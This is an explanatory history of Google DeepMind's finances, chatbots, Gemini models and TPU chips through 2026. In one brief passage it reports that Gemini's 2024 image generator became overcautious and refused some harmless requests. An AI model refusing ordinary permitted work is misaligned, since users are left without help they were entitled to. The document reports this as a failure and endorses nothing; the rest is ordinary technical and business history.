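DeepMind trained its hurricane model on past weather and records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model produces 50 possible scenarios for a storm up to 15 days ahead. In DeepMind's own comparison, its five-day forecasts of a storm's path were about as accurate as the leading European model's three-and-a-half-day forecasts. Extra warning time is a clear public benefit. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began working with the model in 2025, and it predicted storms' paths very well that season.

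Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in London in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into a business. The company aims to design drugs for cancer, immune disorders and other conditions by predicting how molecules will interact before anyone makes them. In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay $82.5 million upfront and almost $3 billion if the work met every target. Johnson & Johnson is also a partner. Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026 from investors including Alphabet, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and a British government fund. *Google DeepMind's London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation* (Koopman, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the company was in early talks about a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion, up from about $17.5 billion.

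Isomorphic had not yet tested any drug of its own in people. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped the first trials would start by the end of that year, but Koopman gives the end of 2026 as the target. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so the valuation reflects investors' hopes and is little evidence of whether the method produces medicines.

Alphabet let outsiders invest in Isomorphic but never in DeepMind. Sharing ownership of a drug company was much easier because Google's search engine did not depend on the company's products.

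### What the accounts show

DeepMind made heavy losses at the start of this period, according to the accounts that British law requires it to file with Companies House, the public register. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reports that "staff costs and other related costs" more than doubled in 2016, from £44.2 million to £104.7 million. These costs include travel, office hardware and software as well as pay. They roughly doubled again in each of the next two years, according to eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* (2018).

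Google lent DeepMind much of the money. At the end of 2018, DeepMind owed £1.04 billion that was due within a year, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. Google's Irish subsidiary then waived the loan and its interest, about £1.1 billion in all, according to the 2019 accounts cited in BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020). DeepMind recorded the waiver as a capital contribution (money from an owner that the company never has to repay), not as revenue.

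The 2019 accounts appeared in December 2020, less than three weeks after AlphaFold's success at CASP14. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* quotes a spokesperson's reply that during the period DeepMind had "laid the foundations" for its breakthroughs. This is the clearest example of DeepMind using scientific success to justify its budget.

| Year | Revenue (£m) | Staff and related costs (£m) | Profit or loss (£m) | Source |
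|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40.2 | 104.7 | about −106, before tax and smaller costs | Quartz |
| 2017 | 54.4 | about 200 | −302.2 | Bloomberg, eFinancialCareers |
| 2018 | 102.8 | 398 | −470.2 | Bloomberg |
| 2019 | 265.5 | 468 | −476.6 | BusinessLIVE, The Standard |
| 2020 | 826.2 | possibly 473 | 43.8 | ITPro |
| 2021 | 1,364.7 | 969.4 | 102.4 | DeepMind |
| 2022 | 1,080.7 | 594.5 | 60.9 | DeepMind |
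| 2023 | 1,526.9 | 826.2 | 112.9 | DeepMind |
| 2024 | 1,325.4 | 1,011.9 | 173.9 | DeepMind |

The 2016 loss is revenue minus both staff costs and a £41.1 million management fee. The 2017 loss is larger than Hodson's £282 million, probably because one figure is before tax and the other after. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* gives staff costs of £473 million for 2019, but this may be the 2020 figure, since reports on the 2019 accounts gave £468 million.

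DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, when its revenue more than tripled and its costs rose only slightly, from about £742 million to about £782 million. These cost estimates add the 2019 loss to that year's revenue and subtract the 2020 profit from that year's revenue, ignoring tax and interest. Other Alphabet companies, DeepMind's only customers, paid it about 36p for each pound it spent in 2019 and about £1.06 in 2020. The increase can't have come from AlphaFold, because its great success came a month before the end of 2020 and DeepMind gave the predictions away.

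According to DeepMind's *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* (2023), by 2022 DeepMind was charging other companies in the group for research at the level of its expenses plus a margin. Its revenue therefore rose and fell with its spending. In 2022 revenue fell by £284 million, mainly because staff costs, including payment in shares, had fallen.

Alphabet isn't entirely free to choose the margin. Tax authorities expect companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would, so that the group doesn't move its profits to wherever taxes are lowest. But no close equivalent of DeepMind publishes its prices, which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

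DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 gives revenue of £1,325.4 million, administrative expenses of £1,114.3 million and an operating profit of £217.2 million. That profit includes £6.1 million of other income, which has to come out before calculating the mark-up:

(1,325.4 − 1,114.3) / 1,114.3 = 211.1 / 1,114.3 = 18.9%.

The same calculation gives 8.9% for 2021, 7.0% for 2022 and 9.8% for 2023, so the average mark-up almost doubled in 2024. Profit rose by more than half that year, although revenue fell by £202 million. At the 2023 rate, DeepMind would have earned about £109 million on its 2024 costs instead of £211 million.

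The change may partly reflect a different mix of costs. Non-staff costs fell from £564 million to £102 million in 2024, and if DeepMind had been passing some of these on without a mark-up, losing them would raise the average mark-up. The mark-up measured against staff costs alone still rose, from 16.5% to 20.9%.

These accounts also cover only one company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, so they are a poor guide to the cost of the AI laboratory. At the end of 2024, the company's only equipment was furniture and fittings with a book value of £176,000. Other Alphabet companies employed all of its workers. It had two directors, neither of them a founder, and a single share, owned by a holding company under Alphabet. DeepMind said the 2023 merger with Google Brain had "no impact on the operations of the company".

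The accounts also show how much the laboratory depended on Google. Each year, Google promised in writing to support the company for at least another twelve months, a much shorter commitment than the ten years of funding in the founders' second term sheet. In 2023, however, DeepMind paid its parent a dividend of £175 million.

Still, Google's cash let researchers pursue major discoveries with less worry about revenue, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). A company that had to cover its own costs might not have spent years trying to predict protein shapes.

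DeepMind's early losses don't show whether the money was well spent. DeepMind records research as an expense in the year it happens, so AlphaFold never appears as an asset, and the accounts exclude any benefit to Google's products or to biologists. The later profits don't show it either, because they come from a formula. DeepMind could have abandoned AlphaFold in 2019 and still reported a profit in 2020 if the rest of Alphabet had agreed to pay the bill.

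## Withheld chatbots, Bard, the 2023 merger and the failed launches

By January 2020, nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google Brain had a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. Google withheld it and a much stronger successor from the public until OpenAI's success made waiting look dangerous. Google then merged its two laboratories and rushed out a series of products, some of which failed badly in public.

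### Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project in about 2018. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as Meena, a network with 2.6 billion weights. The team trained it for 30 days on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. It learned to predict the next reply from up to seven previous messages. In use, it generated 20 possible replies and sent the one it rated most probable.

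To test Meena, the researchers paid people to judge whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would also suit many other remarks. Meena's score was the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. A trivial program that replied only "I don't know" and "ok" scored 70% for sense and 0% for specificity, for an average of 35%.

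In free conversation, people averaged 86%, Meena 79%, and the older chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot 56%. The judges relied on common sense, so they were better at detecting nonsense than falsehood and would often miss a wrong date. In one conversation, Meena said that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "bovine sciences" and that horses go to "Hayvard", which the researchers presented as a successful joke.

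The versions of Meena that best predicted the next token were also the best at conversation. Differences in prediction accounted for about 93% of the variation in human raters' scores. This suggested that the chatbot could be improved simply by using a larger network and more data, which usually make prediction better.

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, joined the project, which became LaMDA. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with 137 billion weights, about 50 times as many as Meena had. Google trained it for almost 58 days on 1,024 TPUs, using text drawn from a collection of 1.56 trillion words.

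The extra size improved LaMDA's conversation but did little for its safety. The researchers therefore collected human ratings of thousands of replies and trained LaMDA to predict how people would rate its own drafts:

1. LaMDA writes several possible replies.
2. It estimates how likely each one is to be safe and discards those below a threshold.
3. It ranks the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), where P is the estimated probability that raters would agree.
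4. It can check the winning draft with a search tool, a calculator and a translator, then rewrite it.

Suppose one reply has probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and another has 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The scores are 2.7 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.2 and 2.4 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 3.7, so LaMDA picks the second, although it is slightly less likely to make sense.

The last step could remove made-up claims. In one example, LaMDA drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibition. The search found no support for this, and LaMDA replaced it with a fact about her Japanese flower arranging.

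Even so, only 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims were supported by a known source. People with access to the same search tools did much better. Google's main business was answering questions, so an error rate anywhere near one in four would be harder to tolerate than it might be in a toy.

### Why Google held them back

De Freitas and Shazeer wanted to let outside researchers use the chatbot, build it into the Google Assistant and offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly refused, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said Google's leaders rejected even a limited release of Meena because it did not meet the safety and fairness standards in the company's published AI Principles.

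Google had other reasons for caution. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler. Google's executives worried about the company's reputation and its search advertising. A chatbot that answers questions directly could also send fewer readers to the websites that Google's search engine depends on. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. It is unclear how much this expense influenced the earlier refusals.

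These reasons all favoured waiting, so the refusals don't show how much the AI Principles mattered. Google had little to lose by keeping its promise while no competitor had a popular chatbot. Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters.

In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine gave executives another reason to hesitate when he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient. Google said his concerns had no merit and fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. According to Lemoine, the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA that May but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy inside Google.

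LaMDA's descriptions of its feelings were poor evidence that it had any. When Thoppilan and colleagues began conversations with a single line in which LaMDA introduced itself as Mount Everest, it stayed in character in 91% of its replies. Months before Lemoine went public, they had also warned that people might attribute a personality to such systems.

In a 2026 podcast interview, Pichai defended the decision to wait, saying that Google had held LaMDA back because of concerns about its quality and safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). LaMDA's test results support this explanation, though it is also more flattering to Google than having missed an opportunity. Hassabis has admitted that the public was far more tolerant of chatbots making things up than Google had expected, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian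 Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026).

### ChatGPT and the launch of Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting in December, Pichai and Jeff Dean still warned employees that mistakes could hurt Google's reputation more than a small company's, Gizmodo reported. But Pichai had declared a "code red", an internal emergency that overrode existing plans. Page and Brin, who had left daily management in 2019, returned for several meetings and approved plans to add chatbot features to the search engine.

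A New York Times article reprinted by Deccan Herald describes slides from a meeting of the Advanced Technology Review Council, held less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. DeepMind's founders had been given this committee of executives in 2021 instead of independence. The council reviewed plans for new products, and Google intended to unveil more than 20 the following year. The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. Google would prioritize accuracy and safety in the search chatbot. It set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to "curb" hateful, dangerous or false output without necessarily preventing it.

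The lower bar was partly realistic, because nobody knew how to prevent all such output. But the competition had changed since Google refused to release Meena, while the technology's flaws were much the same. The council was also badly placed to resist commercial pressure, since its members helped run the company under threat.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Many journalists and analysts thought Google was rushing to announce before Microsoft, according to Wikipedia's *Google Gemini*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, boasted to The Verge that "we made them dance".

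In a promotional video, someone asked Bard what to tell a nine-year-old about discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had done that in 2004, 17 years before the James Webb was launched. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, wiping out $100 billion of its market value. Coulter and Bensinger also blame the fall on a company event that failed to impress investors, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

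Microsoft's demonstration also contained factual errors, but its shares had no comparable fall, so Google may have been right that it had more to lose. Still, the difficulty of testing a chatbot doesn't excuse this mistake, because Google had chosen the example itself and only had to check a few sentences.

The following week, Hennessy said Google had hesitated because of errors like this (Fortune, 2023). In early March, employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans after what Mollman (2023) describes as a "demoralizing" demonstration. On 21 March, Google opened Bard to a waiting list in the United States and Britain, calling it an experiment. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA. The team grew to several hundred people. According to The Information, legal reviews of new features could now start and finish in a day, and work that had taken a quarter took a week.

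### The merger

By then, Alphabet was paying for two sets of large language models. Google had LaMDA and PaLM (540 billion weights), and DeepMind had Gopher (280 billion) and Chinchilla (70 billion). In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis says that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two leading projects. Combining the laboratories would commit their chips and researchers to one model, Gemini.

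The merger of April 2023 gave DeepMind's leaders most of the positions that controlled research. Hassabis became head of the combined laboratory. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Google Brain, joined the research leadership under DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, and Eli Collins became vice president of product. In their announcement, Pichai and Hassabis called Dean's new role as chief scientist "elevated", but people familiar with the change told Fortune (2023) that he would no longer manage large teams.

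In a message on Google DeepMind's website, Hassabis also announced a Scientific Board, led by Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the laboratory's research. Its members would come from across the merged organisations (Google DeepMind, 2023). He did not mention outside members, who had been central to the boards that DeepMind's founders once proposed.

To make the merger work, Hassabis used a method he knew from making video games. Researchers at DeepMind normally explored their own ideas. When one looked ready, managers formed a "strike team", whose members stopped open-ended research and worked on the same code toward a defined goal. DeepMind had built AlphaGo and AlphaFold this way. Sharing code lets each group use the others' improvements and test whether all the changes work together. Otherwise, a London researcher's improvement might need weeks of rewriting before anyone in California could try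 it.

Mallaby gives this method much of the credit for Gemini overtaking OpenAI's models on benchmarks within two and a half years. He says Google Brain had nothing like it, which seems a little unfair to the team that had rebuilt Google Translate in months. Google's chips and money must also have helped, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the management method.

The merger gave DeepMind more computing power, access to products with billions of users, and control of Google's most important models, but DeepMind lost much of its freedom to choose what to work on. Fortune (2025) describes the merged laboratory as focused almost entirely on general AI models that could keep pace with competitors. Hassabis told Mallaby that building Gemini is no longer a distraction from AGI, because improving such models is now the scientific work. He may be right, but running a laboratory with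 product deadlines also gives him a reason to believe this.

The laboratory later took over some of the products too. The Gemini app team joined Google DeepMind in October 2024. In early 2025 it was followed by the teams for AI Studio, a tool for trying out the models, and for the service that lets other companies' software use Gemini, as Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google's DeepMind for faster progress* reports. These moves shortened the path from research to users, and they also placed the people responsible for studying the models' risks in an organisation that had to release those models.

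### The Gemini video

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 with a six-minute video. In it, a person drew a duck, moved cups around and made hand gestures, and Gemini seemed to watch and reply aloud in real time.

Google's staff had instead given the model still images from the footage along with typed questions, and a voice-over read out its answers. The typed questions also gave the model more help than those in the video. In one scene, a hand silently makes three gestures and Gemini recognises the game of rock, paper, scissors. In the real request, staff showed the model all three gestures together, asked what the person was doing and added a hint that it was a game.

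Google had published the real requests in a blog post for developers, and it said in a note under the video that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays. But it did not say in the video or the note that nobody had spoken to Gemini. After Bloomberg reported how Google had made the video, Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, replied that the requests and answers were real and that the video showed what using Gemini "could look like".

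Pressure to look as good as OpenAI probably led to this failure. Testing played no part, since Google's staff knew exactly what the model had done. Google changed its demonstrations afterwards. In May 2024 it showed Project Astra, a prototype assistant that could see and talk, and stated that it had filmed each part in a single take and in real time.

### The image generator

In February 2024, Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini and let it create pictures of people. Users who asked for a German soldier from 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for popes and America's founding fathers produced similar errors.

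The fault came from Google's attempt to counter stereotypes, which image generators tend to pick up from pictures on the internet. They may draw nearly every doctor as a white man, for example. Google had tuned its system to show a range of people, but Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran its search and advertising products, explained that the tuning had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google did not publish the details, but Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of its AI ethics team, suggested that the system might be adding words about ethnicity to users' requests.

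If so, adding "diverse" to "a group of doctors" would give a reasonable result, but adding it to "German soldiers in 1943" would give a historically inaccurate one, because an image model follows the prompt without checking it against history.

Google stopped the chatbot from drawing people on 22 February. Pichai told employees that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures and more testing by people trying to provoke failures. Hassabis hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks, but Google only began offering it again in late August, to paying users and with a new image model.

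Haste explains this case fairly well. The errors appeared in response to ordinary historical requests, so testing a few dozen such requests would probably have exposed the problem. The repair took six months, which suggests that the fault was much harder to fix than to find.

### AI Overviews

On 14 May 2024, Google began showing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above search results for users across the United States. Within days, people were sharing the worst answers. One suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, and another recommended eating at least one small rock a day.

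Like LaMDA's checking step, AI Overviews found relevant web pages and used a language model to write an answer from them. The advice about glue came from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit, and the advice about rocks came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Few serious pages discuss how many rocks to eat, so The Onion's article was one of the best matches. Thoppilan and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that an answer with a source can still be inaccurate.

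Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, responded on 30 May that some screenshots were fake but others had exposed real weaknesses. Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of satire and users' posts where they could mislead. Reid also said that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview had produced an answer that broke Google's content policies. That figure is a poor measure of accuracy, because an answer can be wrong without breaking a content policy. Google kept the feature and extended it to more than 100 countries that October.

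This failure is harder to blame on haste. Google had tested an earlier version on volunteers for a year and had answered billions of their queries. Rare errors can survive a lot of testing. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is absurd enough to make the news. If testers check 10,000 random answers, their chance of finding even one is

1 − 0.99999^10,000 = 9.5%.

If the public then receives 100 million answers a day, about 1,000 of them will be absurd. People will also look for more once the first examples spread. Thoppilan and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with LaMDA, whose testers mostly found common problems and missed rare ones.

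But Google could have started with questions that have plenty of reliable sources, and kept jokes and forum posts out of its answers to other questions, without finding every bad answer in advance. It introduced restrictions like these within about two weeks of the complaints, so it evidently knew how to build them. I think Google could hardly have avoided the errors, but it didn't have to show them to so many people at once.

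### Lawsuits and a late model

Some later failures led to lawsuits. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over AI Overviews that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers because of them. Testing before launch could not cover every business that an answer might defame, so to protect businesses Google would have to check claims about them as the system generates them, or correct false ones quickly.

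In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google, De Freitas, Shazeer and the chatbot company the two men had founded after Google refused to release LaMDA. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to one of the company's characters. Google, which had recently paid to license the company's technology and rehired both founders, denied any part in designing or running the app. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle her case and those of several other families. A settlement doesn't establish who was at fault, but the deaths and injuries alleged in these cases are a good reason not to dismiss Google's early caution as timidity.

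Despite these public failures, the Gemini app had 900 million regular users by May 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

That same month, Google announced a new model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised to release it in June. The company missed that date and another in mid-July, and still hadn't released the model in early August. Google said it was testing the model, but three of the laboratory's engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that the delay came from Google's failure to prioritize coding, where its competitors had moved ahead. If they are right, Google was again withholding a model, but this time because it wasn't competitive enough.

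## Gemini and the chips it runs on, 2023 to 2026

Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, eight months after merging its two laboratories to build one main model. Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and can offer a new model to the billions of people who already use its products. Investors often treat this combination as a lasting advantage, and Gemini's record is a reasonable test of that view.

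### Gemini 1.0 and a generous comparison

Many earlier AI systems handled pictures by connecting a separate image network to a finished language model. Google instead trained Gemini on text, images, sound and video together from the start. Gemini can divide a picture into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, much as it does with words. An attention layer can then link the word "triangle" in a question to the part of a diagram that shows one. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions that include images, the largest model, Gemini Ultra, scored 59.4%, against 56.8% for the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images.

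Google advertised a different result. Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. But Ultra had worked through each question 32 times and usually gave its most common answer, while GPT-4 had answered once after seeing five examples. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.0 also includes the results under equal conditions:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
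|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts at each question | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| One attempt, after five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Google had roughly caught up with a model that OpenAI had released nine months earlier.

### Mixture of experts

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed in February 2024, performed about as well as Ultra but took much less computing power to train. It used a mixture of experts, a design that Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google Brain had applied to large language networks in 2017.

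In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose a layer has four experts, and the router gives them scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0 for the token "bank". If the layer uses the best two, softmax turns their scores of 2.0 and 1.0 into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If those experts produce 6 and 2, the layer's output is

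0.73 × 6 + 0.27 × 2 = 4.92.

The other two experts do nothing for this token. If each expert has a billion weights, the layer holds four billion but uses only two billion for each token. The chips must still store all four billion, because the next token may go to different experts. During training, the router can also send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others with too little training, so engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use.

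Google does not publish these numbers for Gemini, but they are available for Gemma 4, one of its smaller open-weight models. NVIDIA (2026) lists 25.2 billion weights, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. Each layer has 128 experts and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that all tokens share. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token, which comes to about 23 billion operations, compared with 151 billion if every weight were active.

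### A million tokens at once

A model's context is everything it can take into account at once, including the user's documents and its own reply so far. Gemini 1.0 could handle about 32,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro could handle a million, or roughly 700,000 words, when the limit was 128,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Anthropic's Claude 2.1.

Long inputs are difficult to process because the number of comparisons in each attention calculation grows with the square of the input's length, from about a billion for 32,000 tokens to a trillion for a million. Google did not disclose how Gemini 1.5 limited this computation. One common method is sliding-window attention, which Gemma 4 uses. Some layers compare each token only with the tokens shortly before it. With a window of 1,000 tokens, a million-token input requires only a billion comparisons in each of those layers.

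Memory is another problem. The model stores a key and a value for every earlier token so that it does not have to recalculate them. Take an invented model with 50 layers, each storing eight keys and eight values per token, with 128 numbers in each and two bytes per number:

50 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 204,800 bytes per token.

A million tokens would fill about 205 gigabytes, more than the 192 gigabytes of memory attached to one of Google's 2025 chips.

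In Google's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a single sentence hidden in a million tokens more than 99% of the time. When the researchers hid 100 separate facts, it recovered only a little over 60% of them. They also gave the model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

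### Reasoning and agents

In December 2024, Google presented Gemini 2.0 as a model for agents, which take actions through other software. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes 2.5 Pro as a "thinking model" that can also process three hours of video. A thinking model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of steps that lead to correct answers, and the model can spend longer on harder problems. This takes more computation, since a model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer generates 26 times as much text as it would for the answer alone.

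Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model with a clear lead over its rivals. In March 2025 it took first place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. With a lead of about 40 points, it would be expected to win roughly 56% of votes against the second-place model. That July, a version that ran longer before answering solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score that an OpenAI model matched.

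Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent as an agent. An outside developer connected it to the video game Pokémon Blue, which it finished in 813 hours, and in about half that time with improved supporting software. Google noted that the model, which could accept a million tokens, tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once the context grew well beyond 100,000. It also trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at programming, fixing 63.8% of the real software faults in the SWE-bench Verified test, compared with Claude's 70.3%.

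### Gemini 3 and seven months without a successor

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, against 26.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Within weeks, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, three years after Pichai had done the same at Google because of ChatGPT. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai told investors that Google led LMArena's rankings for text, vision and turning images into video.

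The lead didn't last. In February 2026 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, then its most advanced model for complex tasks, and it released no larger model for more than seven months. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list of the documents that accompany its models, shows four successive versions of Flash, the smaller and faster line, between May and September, but no entry for 3.5 Pro, which Google had promised for June.

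By late September, Google's small model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had overtaken its large one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scoring 41 to 30 on a combined index of AI tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. The scores come from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from all the main developers.

### Gemini 4

Google then released four models in seven weeks. Argon went to selected users on 30 September, and to developers and paying subscribers on 13 October. Carbon followed on 28 October. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google at first restricted it to trusted cyber defenders, people who protect computer systems from attack. Google had refused even a limited release of Meena, but it opened Carbon to developers after 13 days. It released Hydrogen, a cheaper model, on 12 November and Neon on 18 November.

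| Date in 2026 | Model | Index score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Argon | 53 (old index) | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| 27 October | Argon | 50 (new index) | Sixth |
| 28 October | Carbon | 59 | First |
| 17 November | Carbon | 60 | Third |
| 18 November | Neon | 61 | Third |

Argon fell from level with GPT-6 Astra to seven points behind it because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in the index on 27 October, not because either model improved. The index now gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The change shifted Argon's standing more than most new models shift their makers' standing, so a lead of one or two points means little.

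Carbon's most distinctive result was how often it declined to answer a question instead of giving a wrong answer. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it answered 58% of factual questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all questions, and declined the others. Working back from the published scores, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would get about 65% right and 17% wrong. A user who can't check the answers might prefer Carbon, even though Opus gets more right. Google's executives had worried about wrong answers of this kind when they withheld LaMDA.

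### Where Gemini stands in December 2026

Neon is third on the latest ranking, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It has also closed the gap in coding that engineers had blamed for the delay of 3.5 Pro. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scored 59 as a coding agent, while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 58. Neon cost $6.86 per task, compared with $15.47 for Fable and $12.61 for Opus.

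Other testers disagree about how good Gemini 4 Neon is. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares recent models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. It ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first and calls Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated". *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Neon came first on the LiveBench tests with 87.4%, but it dates the data to 12 days before Neon's release, which makes the result hard to trust. Google is clearly one of the three strongest developers again, but probably not the strongest.

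Its position with the public is stronger. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 and more than a billion a year later. Over the same year, the tokens Google's models processed for other companies' software rose from 7 billion a minute to nearly 32 billion. The research firm Comscore estimated that Gemini's share of US questions to seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not publish its margins of error, as Rijo points out, but a change that large is unlikely to be noise.

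Most of these people don't use the top-ranked models. Since 9 October, free accounts have had only Flash-Lite, the smallest model in the app.

### Why Google began making chips

After Google Brain's success with speech recognition, Jeff Dean estimated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would need to double the computing capacity of its data centres. Doing that with ordinary servers would have been very expensive, so Google designed the TPU, a chip that did little except the arithmetic of neural networks. The first TPUs were working in its data centres by 2015, after 15 months of development.

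Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies rows of inputs by a grid of weights and adds up the results. An ordinary processor repeatedly fetches numbers from memory and writes results back, which can take more time and energy than the multiplication. The TPU avoids much of this memory access by using a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours on each clock tick. It is called systolic because data moves through it in pulses, like blood pumped by the heart.

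Suppose a grid holds the weights 2 and 1 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. The chip has to process the inputs (5, 6) and (1, 2). The first number of each input enters the top row from the left, and the second enters the bottom row one step later. Each cell multiplies the number arriving from the left by its weight and adds any total arriving from above. It then passes the new total down and the original number to the right.

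| Step | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 1) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 2 = 10 | | | |
| 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 10 + 6 × 3 = **28** | |
| 3 | | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 + 2 × 3 = **8** | 5 + 6 × 4 = **29** |
| 4 | | | | 1 + 2 × 4 = **9** |

The finished results, in bold, come out of the bottom of the grid as (28, 29) for the first input and (8, 9) for the second. The chip reads each input once and writes no intermediate totals back to memory. With a long stream of inputs, every cell is busy at almost every step.

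The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Each could do a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second:

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 = about 92 trillion operations a second.

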